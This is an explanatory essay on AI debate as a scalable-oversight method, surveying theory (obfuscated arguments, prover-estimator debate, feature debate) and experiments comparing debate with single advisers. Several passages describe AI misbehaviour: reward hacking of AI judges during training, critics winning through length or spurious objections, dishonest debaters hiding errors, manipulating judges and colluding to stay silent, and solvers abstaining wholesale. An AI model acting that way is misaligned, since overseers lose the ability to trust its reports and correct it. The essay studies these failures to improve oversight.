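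It would help the client to have a reason to believe that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. In the cryptography example, he can get one from computer scientists, who can tell him that finding factors is hard, while checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier. In physics, the expert may have only a feeling, from having solved many problems, that this way of setting up the question gets messy. That may be a good reason, but it's hard to defend in a debate. It's also unclear how well hidden the errors were, since Barnes said that nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts.

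A client who checked the report on his own would do no better. The opponent at least warns the client that the answer is wrong, but the client can't verify the warning.

One remedy is to make the contractor write out everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates that an honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computing, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But the debaters must produce the full argument in steps that a human could judge. For a change to a computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

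This remedy also gives up much of what an opponent was supposed to add in theory. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. The hope had been to reach PSPACE and beyond. An opponent can still save the client a lot of reading, but he can't vouch for arguments too large for anyone to write down.

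### Doubting without finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover (here the contractor) splits her answer into smaller claims, and the estimator (here the opponent) gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim to examine next, which the opponent did in earlier versions. To profit, she has to show that one of the estimator's probabilities is wrong and in which direction.

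In each round, she says whether the opponent's last estimate was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim he was estimating into smaller ones. He gives probabilities for the smaller claims, and these imply a new probability for the one she split. If she said "too low", she wins the difference from him when the new probability is higher and pays him the difference when it is lower. Once the claims are small enough, the client checks one himself, and the client's verdict replaces the new probability. The stakes grow from round to round. Before the first round, she also gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable the opponent considers her answer.

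The opponent can beat her on the fabricated report without finding the error. He gives "yes" a probability near zero, so she gets almost nothing at the start. When she splits her answer in two, he says that one half is false and that it is equally likely to be either one. She doesn't know which half it is, so she can't profitably bet against him. When the splitting reaches a single claim, he gives it a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. If she bets that this is too low, she wins a tiny amount nearly every time and loses almost the whole stake once in 1,024 times, so her average gain is zero.

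Now suppose that "yes" is true and she knows why, but the opponent dishonestly gives it a 10% probability. If he switches to honest probabilities in the next round, she wins about 90% of that round's stake. But he can reduce his error more gradually. He says there is a 90% chance that one of her two claims is false, without saying which. This is consistent with his earlier 10% and gives each claim a 55% probability, which cuts his error from 90 percentage points to 45. He can halve the error again at every level, and after ten levels less than a tenth of a point is left for the client to catch. His estimates also look much like those an honest opponent would give for a fabricated report.

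To limit this, the contractor needs a breakdown whose conclusion doesn't change too easily when its parts do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, changing each smaller claim's true answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the changes are related. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most do. A critic has to discredit two of the eight to produce a tie. If he picks the two at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being discredited, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all twelve studies to be favourable, and they were, discrediting any one would be enough, and ρ would be 12.

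Stability determines how many debates the protocol saves. Suppose the 1,024 claims are arranged in five levels, with four claims under each conclusion. If each conclusion needs all four, ρ is 4. If any three are enough and all four are true, ρ is 2. Training needs on the order of ρ⁵ debates, with one factor of ρ for each level, before it gives a useful signal. That is 1,024 debates in the first case, which is no better than a random search, and 32 in the second.

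The paper proves two guarantees. A contractor who answers correctly, has a stable breakdown and can answer every smaller question in it is sure of a certain average payoff, whatever the opponent does and however much computing power he has. If a contractor sometimes answers wrongly, some opponent with not too much more computing power than she has can hold her to roughly that payoff times the share of questions she gets right. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so a dishonest contractor can't win by making her breakdown unstable. An honest contractor with an unstable breakdown may still lose, because the first guarantee doesn't cover her.

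As a result, some correct answers will fail because nobody can find a stable way to support them. Mathematical proofs are the obvious case, since one bad step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. The question about the treatment is mostly of the second kind, although a single finding of liver damage could still outweigh many favorable results.

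The guarantees also concern only averages over many questions. They describe what training would reward, but the client can't use them to judge whether this week's report is sound. The proof shows only that a good opponent exists, because the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. The bound on his computing power contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten. The main theorem originally relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

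Barnes was impressed by the mathematics in Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but wrote that it should not substantially change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She was more excited about experiments. Her caution seems right for reports in which every claim has to hold, because there the protocol gives the honest side little more than a random search would.

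### Questions that take longer to prove than to doubt

Sometimes the contractor's argument is sound, but the client runs out of time before she gets to the end of it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a simple model, *feature debate*. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the right answer depends on some of them. Two debaters take turns revealing one feature at a time, for *N* turns each. They can't lie, because the judge could check a disputed feature and penalise the liar. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates his belief after every revelation. The debater whose answer is closer to his final belief wins.

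If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all without help, so the debate reaches the true answer. If it depends on even one more feature, the debate can fail completely.

Suppose the treatment is safe only if it leaves all ten of a patient's major organs unharmed, and it does. The client initially thinks each organ is as likely to be harmed as not. The contractor uses his six turns to show the client six healthy organs, and the opponent uses his six to state irrelevant facts. Four organs remain, so the client's belief in "yes" ends at (1/2)^4, or about 6%, and the opponent wins without saying anything false. In general, a "yes" that depends on *K* features takes *K* turns to prove, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.

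The judge in this model naively treats the features as if they had come up by chance. A shrewder client would notice that the opponent talked about parking when naming a single harmed organ would have won him the debate. If the opponent knows the medical facts, his failure to name one is strong evidence for "yes". Kovařík and Carey suggest another remedy, which is to allow broader claims that the other side can dispute. The contractor could then claim that all ten organs are unharmed, and the opponent would have to name one that isn't.

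A time limit also favours whoever has a few strong pieces of evidence over someone with many weak ones. Say the contractor has ten independent findings that each double the odds of "yes", and the opponent has two that each divide them by four. If the odds start even, all the evidence together makes them 64 to 1 in favour. But with two turns each, the client hears only two of the contractor's findings and both of the opponent's, which makes the odds 4 to 1 against. Broader claims help less here, because no single fact the contractor left out is decisive.

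With other questions, the last revelation can still change the client's mind. The answer may depend on whether the number of true features is odd or even. For example, a journal retracts a trial, an appeal reverses the retraction, and a further review reverses the appeal. Whether the trial still counts depends on how many reversals there were. If each of ten possible reversals has a 50% chance of having happened, the client stays at 50% until he has heard about all of them. If each has only a 1% chance, then each time he learns of one, he thinks it was probably the last. He is about 92% sure of the answer after the first, and about 93% sure of the opposite answer after the second. Kovařík and Carey call such debates unstable. This differs from the failure of ρ-stability, though in both cases small changes can overturn the conclusion.

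The opponent can also stall. For example, he reveals that the laboratory lost its licence, the client loses confidence, and the contractor has to use a turn to explain that a second laboratory repeated the tests. If each objection takes her three turns to answer, he can soon use up her time.

The client can look for signs of this by hearing the debate twice with the speaking order reversed. Suppose he ends up 80% sure of "yes" when the contractor speaks last and 30% sure when the opponent does. At least one of these figures must be off by at least 25 points. Kovařík and Carey recommend this comparison as a common-sense warning sign. But a small difference doesn't show that the debate is working, since "no" wins in either order in the example of the ten organs.

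A client who checks the report without an opponent can also run out of time, so an honest contractor with a long argument may fail in that case too. But then nobody uses half the time to distract the client or gets the last word against the contractor.

### What the client rewards

The client has been trying to reward supported answers, but his instructions may not achieve this even if he follows them. The most natural instruction is to side with whoever he thinks is right. Abram Demski objects that a judge who does this has little reason to rule for a debater who catches the other in a lie, since the liar's answer may still be true. For example, if the opponent proves that the contractor invented a quotation, but the client still thinks the treatment is probably safe, he pays the contractor for an unsupported "yes".

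Demski illustrates another problem with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Two AI debaters have to give him the sum of a long list. The first says 92 and refuses to break it down. The second says 91, made up of 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second. The first debater calls this a lie. The judge can't check either sum. He knows that whoever speaks first can pick the true answer and usually does, so he sides with the first debater. Under this rule, every supporting claim gives the other side something to attack, so the safest report is a bare "yes".

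Obvious fixes have their own problems. If unanswered claims count as true, the last speaker wins. If a debater loses by being the first to say something provably false, debaters have no reason to say anything the judge can test.

Christiano replies with a rule that depends on how many turns are left in the debate. When none are left, the judge uses his best guess. Before that, he assumes each side could have defended any claim the other left unchallenged. A debater who supports her answer therefore beats one who doesn't, unless the other side challenges the support. If it does, the result depends on the disputed claim, as in the OpenAI trials.

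This gives the contractor a reason to show her work. But early in training, a claim may go unchallenged only because the debaters aren't yet good at spotting errors. Christiano concedes this, and he calls how much a judge may infer from a claim that both sides could defend "basically the open research question". Obfuscated arguments make it hard because each of their claims is easy to defend.

Vanessa Kosoy prefers a judge who gives his honest opinion. She would solve the problem of early training by also training the system on human debates, and would have one side argue for "yes" and the other for "no". Demski thought fixed sides greatly reduced his worries about an honest judge. This arrangement still rewards a true answer even when the contractor's own findings don't support it.

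The client might also come to want something more than an answer. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that extremely capable debaters would mostly stop answering. In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" One debater says 4. The other describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues that rewarding this information would do more good than rewarding "4". A judge who cares about consequences will find it hard to reject that argument. The same holds for almost any question, because the most valuable thing a debater could say is rarely related to the question.

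A commenter replied that the judge can use the information without selecting the answer that contains it. He can rule that 2 + 2 is 4 and still act on the advice, since he has read both answers. Collman accepts this, but says the ruling matters because of what it teaches the debaters. He compares the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked when to have lunch. One adviser says "one o'clock" and another says that the building is on fire. The judge already knows about the fire by the time he rules, but he wants the ruling to teach advisers to mention the next one.

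The reply is therefore strongest when the ruling does not affect later answers. A client who hires the contractor once can pay for the answer to his question and keep the useful extras. If he hires her every month, or if she is an AI model in training, he may well want to encourage the extras. He could pay for them separately, but she would then have a reason to look for news that pleases him instead of phoning the specialists.

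The commenter also asked why a rational judge would pick the non-answer if doing so is harmful overall. Collman replied that it will sometimes be the right choice, which makes manipulation harder to recognise. When a judge rewards a debater for ignoring the question, an observer can't easily tell whether the judge had a good reason or was manipulated.

Collman considers several fixes. Limiting answers to "yes" and "no" removes most of the problem in practice, and the client's question already has that form. But it rules out some useful replies, such as pointing out that the question rests on a misunderstanding. Adding an advocate who reminds the judge of the rules would help only sometimes, because skilled debaters would ignore the question only if they expected the reminder to fail. Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem arises when debaters play optimally and the human judge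 cares about consequences. He is much less sure when it would begin to matter for real systems, though he expects debaters to move gradually from clarifying the question to adding to it, and then to ignoring it.

Judges can also err consistently in one direction. Geoffrey Irving warns that systematic human bias can corrupt the standard that debate is meant to reproduce, even before training begins. He is especially worried about using AI for safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A client who badly wants the treatment to work may have a similar bias. Irving thinks some protocols may withstand some kinds of systematic error. Unbiased judges would still not be enough, because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as a requirement.

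All of these problems with the judge can arise without an opponent. A contractor who reports to the client alone can rely on what the client already believes, flatter the client's hopes, or fill the report with useful news about something else. A good opponent may point this out, but could also do the same.

### Opponents who don't know or won't tell

An opponent facing an obfuscated argument at least knows that something is wrong, but in other cases he may not. If he and the contractor both rely on the same published trial, and the manufacturer never released the liver data, neither of them will mention liver damage. The contractor's "yes" may then be false, but it is still supported if she inquired properly and reported what she found.

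The opponent cannot expose an unsupported answer when he doesn't know what inquiries the questioner made. He may know a great deal about livers and still be unable to tell whether she phoned the liver specialist, because the specialist won't take his calls or her log is private. Giving the opponent access to her records may help the client more than hiring a better-qualified opponent.

Hiring more opponents helps only if they don't all miss the same forgeries. If three opponents each catch 80% of forgeries and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8%. But if half of each opponent's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, together they still miss about 10%. Copies of one AI model seem especially likely to share blind spots. Their agreement can also mislead a client who has learned to treat an opponent's silence as evidence, as he sensibly did with the ten organs.

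Kovařík and Carey assume at first that both debaters know everything about the world, and they list imperfect information among the first things to add. They also expect unequal skill to matter. A stronger debater may win from the weaker position, and a losing debater may complicate matters on purpose, as Go players do, hoping for a chance to recover. If a client hires a cheap opponent to challenge an expensive contractor, the contractor's victory is therefore only limited evidence that her answer is right.

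The opponent may also know about a forgery and prefer to keep quiet. Rewards that aren't zero-sum encourage this attitude, which Kovařík and Carey sum up as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

A bounty doesn't rule out collusion. In the contractor model, the opponent earns 50 for exposing a forgery, and the contractor loses her fee of 100. If the client catches nothing himself, she would pay up to 100 for the opponent's silence, and he would accept anything above 50. Raising the bounty to 100 prevents this bribe, but she could then submit an obvious forgery, let him expose it and share his 100, whereas abstaining would earn her only 40. If the two can trust each other, no bounty makes abstention their best joint choice.

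The client can make such deals harder by hiding each one's identity from the other and changing the pairs often. This may not be enough if both are copies of one AI model, since each can probably predict what the other will do without communicating. Kovařík and Carey consider a second debate about whether the debaters are arguing fairly, but warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question. The second debate would also need its own debaters, who might have the same reasons to keep quiet.

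Unlike shared ignorance, shared interest can arise only once the client has hired an opponent. If the opponent stays silent, the client can still check the report as well as he could before, but he may take the silence as a sign that the report is sound and stop checking.

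## What experiments with debate and single advisers found

An opponent is worth hiring only if judges side with the honest party more often when he takes part. Most experiments test this by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. The client was in much the same position as this judge before he hired an opponent, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is too.

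In nearly all these experiments, the adviser or debater succeeds by persuading the judge, unlike the contractor, who is on flat pay. But many of the judges, like her, ask questions and then report an answer, so we may learn more about her behaviour from them than from the advisers.

### Judges who hadn't read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard questions, each with two possible answers, about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, one person defended the right answer and another the wrong one, while in a consultancy a single person defended one answer, which was right half the time. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's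 debate team.

Debaters scored points according to the probability that the judge finally gave their answer. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. These points counted only towards a leaderboard. The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever their score, so money gave them no more reason to be right than the flat fee gives the contractor. Unlike her, though, they didn't earn the same for less work.

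Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The comparison was also a little uneven, because the researchers added consultancies only in June, four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debater can quote that evidence, just as an opponent could supply the second half of the liver specialist's remark.

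Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, and a third of these errors, about eight, came from judges who stopped too early. In 25% of these errors, the judge decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after changing sides. The corresponding figures for consultancies were 8% and 4%. The length penalty gave judges only a small reason to stop, since another round was worth requesting if it would raise their probability for the right answer from 80% to 83%. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait a round or rewarding them more for being right.

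Judges may also score worse by questioning a lone adviser than by asking nothing. A judge who said 50-50 at the start and asked nothing would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies. The length penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of that, and the rest comes from confident mistakes, which lower the score sharply. For example, giving the right answer a probability of only 5% scores −4.3. If the researchers had paid judges by this score, those in consultancies would have earned more on average by asking nothing.

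When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, and judges were right more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence about debates between current models.

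### Advisers who choose their own answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges too. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. The researchers told the advisers to be persuasive but didn't train them with any reward. In debates, they used the most persuasive of four drafts.

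Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the answers. The researchers call consultancy a weak baseline because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. Whether judges did better with a debate than alone, which is a harder test, depended on the task.

In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone, but all of them did better still when they read the text themselves. In five other tasks, on subjects such as science, maths and logic, the debaters had no more information than the judge. GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with debate (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro did not (*p* = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than alone. A task with images showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.11). Debate therefore looks more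 useful for conveying facts from the contractor's interviews to the client than for making up for the client's lack of medical training.

An opponent can also find the error and still lose. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, and the losing side had often correctly pointed out the flaw.

The contractor chooses her own answer, so experiments that assign answers may not apply well to her. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the sessions in which the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden text, 84% on tasks without one, and 71% on the task with images.

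Judges who heard only this adviser were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they rejected many more of its wrong answers but also somewhat more of its right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, overall accuracy was higher without the opponent. On the other tasks, the judge that handled debates best was about as accurate with the opponent as without, while weaker judges were less accurate with the opponent.

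Suppose an adviser gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and a judge accepts them all. The judge is right 88% of the time but misses every error. Now suppose an opponent is added, and the judge rejects 6 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. The judge's accuracy falls to 84%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 12% to 7%. A client who hired the contractor mainly to catch unsafe treatments may well prefer the second result.

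The questioner would still know only that fewer of the answers he accepts are false. Kenton and colleagues marked answers against a key and did not measure whether the adviser had good grounds for them, so a lucky guess counted as a success.

### Measuring how much honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy at all. In a trial on maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would have scored over 90% without providing any oversight.

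They instead measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. For each question, an agent argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. The *agent score difference* is

log *p*ᵀ − log *p*ᶠ,

where *p*ᵀ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent argues for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is zero and honesty earns the agent nothing.

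For their experiment, the researchers used a version based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(*p*ᵀ − *p*ᶠ), so the highest possible score is 2. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and stronger models argued about 100 grade-school maths problems, sometimes with a calculator. As in the 2024 experiments, the researchers told the agents which answer to defend and did not train them.

| What the judge hears | Score |
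|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| One adviser, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

The ranges cover different numbers of turns and speaking orders. The results come from one judge model and 100 problems, so the smaller differences mean little. Debate scored highest, but most of its score probably reflects the judge's own ability to do grade-school maths, since the judge already scores 1.24 without help. The client can't judge the medicine, so his score without help might be close to zero.

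Surprisingly, questioning an adviser was much worse than reading a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect the conversation gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told both kinds of agent to defend their assigned answer whether or not it was true, but told only the advisers that their arguments didn't have to be correct either. Still, the client shouldn't assume he is safer just because he can ask the contractor follow-up questions.

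This measure is closely related to *d* − *e* in the contractor model, which is the client's rejection rate for forgeries minus his rejection rate for honest work. With the original numbers, that gap had to be at least 0.28. If the client accepted reports with the probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave, the gap would be about 0.7 with debate and about 0.16 with questioning one adviser. But the benchmark compares true answers with false ones, not honest justifications with forged ones, so an agent that argued for the true answer without doing any work would count as honest.

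### Evaluators who expect the model to be right

In 91% of cases, judges in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran started out undecided, with a probability between 45% and 55%. But a client who has hired a well-regarded contractor starts out expecting her to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators in this position by telling them that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

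Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) present the main experiment in a later conference version. They recruited 106 freelancers to assess GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. It answered normally, with no reward for persuading anyone. Participants gave an initial probability, saw GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check.

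Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them (*p* = 0.19). They could have scored 75% by always believing GPT-4, so the roughly 16 hours each spent on research did not improve their accuracy. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Many participants became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. Finding nothing is good evidence only if they would probably have found a contradiction had the model been wrong. Suppose a short search exposes one in ten wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise a person's confidence in the model's answer only from 75% to 77%. The suggestions didn't help much with searching either. Experts reviewed the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% would lead a layperson towards the right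 answer.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems of similar kinds. Half first read short arguments, written by a model, for both answers. These participants moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. But their overall accuracy, 73%, was not significantly higher than the 69% for those who read no arguments. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time.

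Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the chats from Bowman and colleagues' earlier study, in which non-experts who questioned a model scored about 10 points higher than the model did alone. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when wrong, and they did best when they asked nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions may have led to longer chats, so the extra turns didn't necessarily cause the errors. The questions about stories showed no such pattern. Still, the chats are weaker evidence for the value of questioning than the original scores suggested.

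The Recchia team knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight procedure than they did after hearing one leading model defend the answer it had chosen. A client deciding whether to hire an opponent for the contractor needs this comparison, because the contractor also chooses which answer to defend.

### When the advisers learn from the judge

In the experiments described so far, the advisers followed instructions or competed for a place on a leaderboard. An AI model that trains on a judge's verdicts has much more opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps during such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. *Reward hacking* means exploiting the judge's errors instead of getting better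 at the task.

The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model that didn't change during training and never saw the answer key. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, a critic tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. The same model learned to be both solver and critic.

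Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals were 73.7% and 71.7%. A model rewarded according to the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the fairly small gap of 4.7 percentage points between that model and the one trained without a critic.

Without the critic, accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge approved more solutions but became worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, much like the human evaluators in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This delay in the decline matters more than the two extra points, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop the training. Weaker judges were misled faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

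The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In the contractor model, such an opponent raises *e* along with *d*, so the client rejects honest work as readily as forgeries. A limit of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length, but also kept it from explaining some objections properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such limits will probably lead to hacking the judge by default.

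In similar experiments in 2026, Wells and colleagues also found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but their critic learned to win with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used problems that were too easy. The model and judge could already solve most of them, so there was less for an honest critic to learn.

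The improvement in accuracy doesn't directly show that unsupported answers became rarer, because Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. In maths, a correct answer usually comes with sound reasoning because the right number is hard to guess. But the client's question has only two answers, so a contractor can easily be right without doing any of the work.

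Training can also fail to teach the agents much. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built a version of prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent, called the estimator, gives probabilities instead of having to find the error. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. Larger models checked the final claims. The estimator earned rewards for accurate probabilities, and the prover earned them for finding claims the estimator had misjudged and for breaking questions down in ways that led to the right answer.

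At the smallest model size, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, while the prover earned a negative reward on average and hardly changed its behaviour. The bigger models didn't clearly learn either, although training the largest took four days. In one sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

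Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the incentives and the training method are fundamentally mismatched, and that the problem isn't just a lack of scale. They list small models, shallow breakdowns and the lack of direct training on how to break down claims among the likely causes. They also didn't build test cases with hidden errors or report how accurate the final answers were compared with their baselines. The prover barely changed, so the experiment didn't really test whether honesty earns more reward. It does show that an agent may fail to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, whereas the contractor in the model always finds it.

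### Training an auditor alongside the solver

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup closer to the contractor's situation, because the solver can abstain instead of writing a program and its rewards change during training. If it writes a program, an auditor decides whether to flag the program as wrong. A separate controller adjusts both agents' rewards to get the outcomes a human wants.

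In a simplified version, the human values the outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, not flagged | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 |
| Abstention | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, missed | −1.0 |

If nobody audits, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so the human prefers it to an abstention only when *p* is above 0.55. With a perfect auditor, even an answer that is certain to be wrong is worth 0.5, five times as much as an abstention. Agarwal and colleagues say that the order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values, but that order puts a caught error above an abstention. The client would surely rather the contractor admit that she found nothing than hand in a forgery for him to catch.

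They also work out how the two agents would settle if each responded to the other. Let *B* be the auditor's reward for catching an error, *k* the cost of an audit and *F* the penalty for a false alarm. Let *G* be what the solver gains by misbehaving, and *D* the difference between its rewards for passing an audit and failing one. The two agents are in balance when

share of good answers = (*B* − *k*)/(*B* + *F*), and share audited = *G*/*D*.

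With no penalty for false alarms, the first formula gives the point at which an opponent who earns a bounty and never misses a forgery stops checking. A heavier penalty for the solver increases *D*, but the auditor then checks less often, so the share of good answers stays the same. This balance isn't generally stable in training, so the controller keeps changing the rewards to hold the agents near a state with good answers and few audits.

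The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on programming problems. They report up to 52% fewer hallucinations than with their best alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate coding test, they report 32% fewer than with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. When they trained a solver without an auditor, it learned to abstain on almost everything. The client risks the same result if he pays the contractor too much for finding nothing. Because a solver that always abstains never hallucinates, a fall in hallucinations means little unless we also know how many problems the solver solved.

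This is encouraging for rewards that cover abstention as well as answers. But the rewards in this scheme depend partly on whether an answer is correct. A programmer can often check this by running tests, whereas the client has to rely on someone else's judgement.

### Why the results differ

Debate has helped most when the debaters could show the judge something new, though even then the arguments may not have been the main reason. Kenton and colleagues note that in earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, which used the same kind of stories, judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The client might therefore get much of the benefit by letting the opponent quote from the contractor's interviews. Short debates don't always provide enough of this evidence. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found no significant improvement after debates of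 one or two turns about such stories.

Debate can help only if the judge is able to use what the debaters provide. Gemma 7B seems to have been too weak to benefit, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as capable as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Human judges may also benefit more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference, though each person in the experiment judged only one debate. Results with weak AI judges may therefore underestimate how much an opponent would help the client.

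The reward matters most when the agents are learning. A critic trained to win will learn which weak objections fool the judge, if any do, while a critic that is only told to object can make weak objections without learning this. Training a critic to win doesn't necessarily improve its arguments. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected a critic's most successful attempts as a stand-in for training and found that this added little to accuracy, although having a critic did help.

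### When the questioner's own reward changes

The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues also varied what the questioners knew about their reward. The 192 participants questioned GPT-3.5 and then reported an answer, as the contractor does after her interviews. Each received £18.16 whatever they answered. Half also knew they might earn a £6 bonus, but knowing this had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the model.

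The experiment leaves open whether pay matters. Participants could earn the bonus only by questioning GPT-3.5 so well that the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating the conversation, not by answering correctly, and nobody earned it. The researchers also excluded and replaced anyone who spent less than two minutes per question on average, which is sensible in most studies but here removed the people whom flat pay had made idle.

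The conversations show how correct answers can be unsupported. In 72 of them, participants gave the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together what they learned, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer. But six participants had learned nothing useful from the conversation, and four seem to have given the opposite of the answer they intended. These ten answers had no support from the participants' own questioning, yet the researchers counted them as successes when measuring accuracy.
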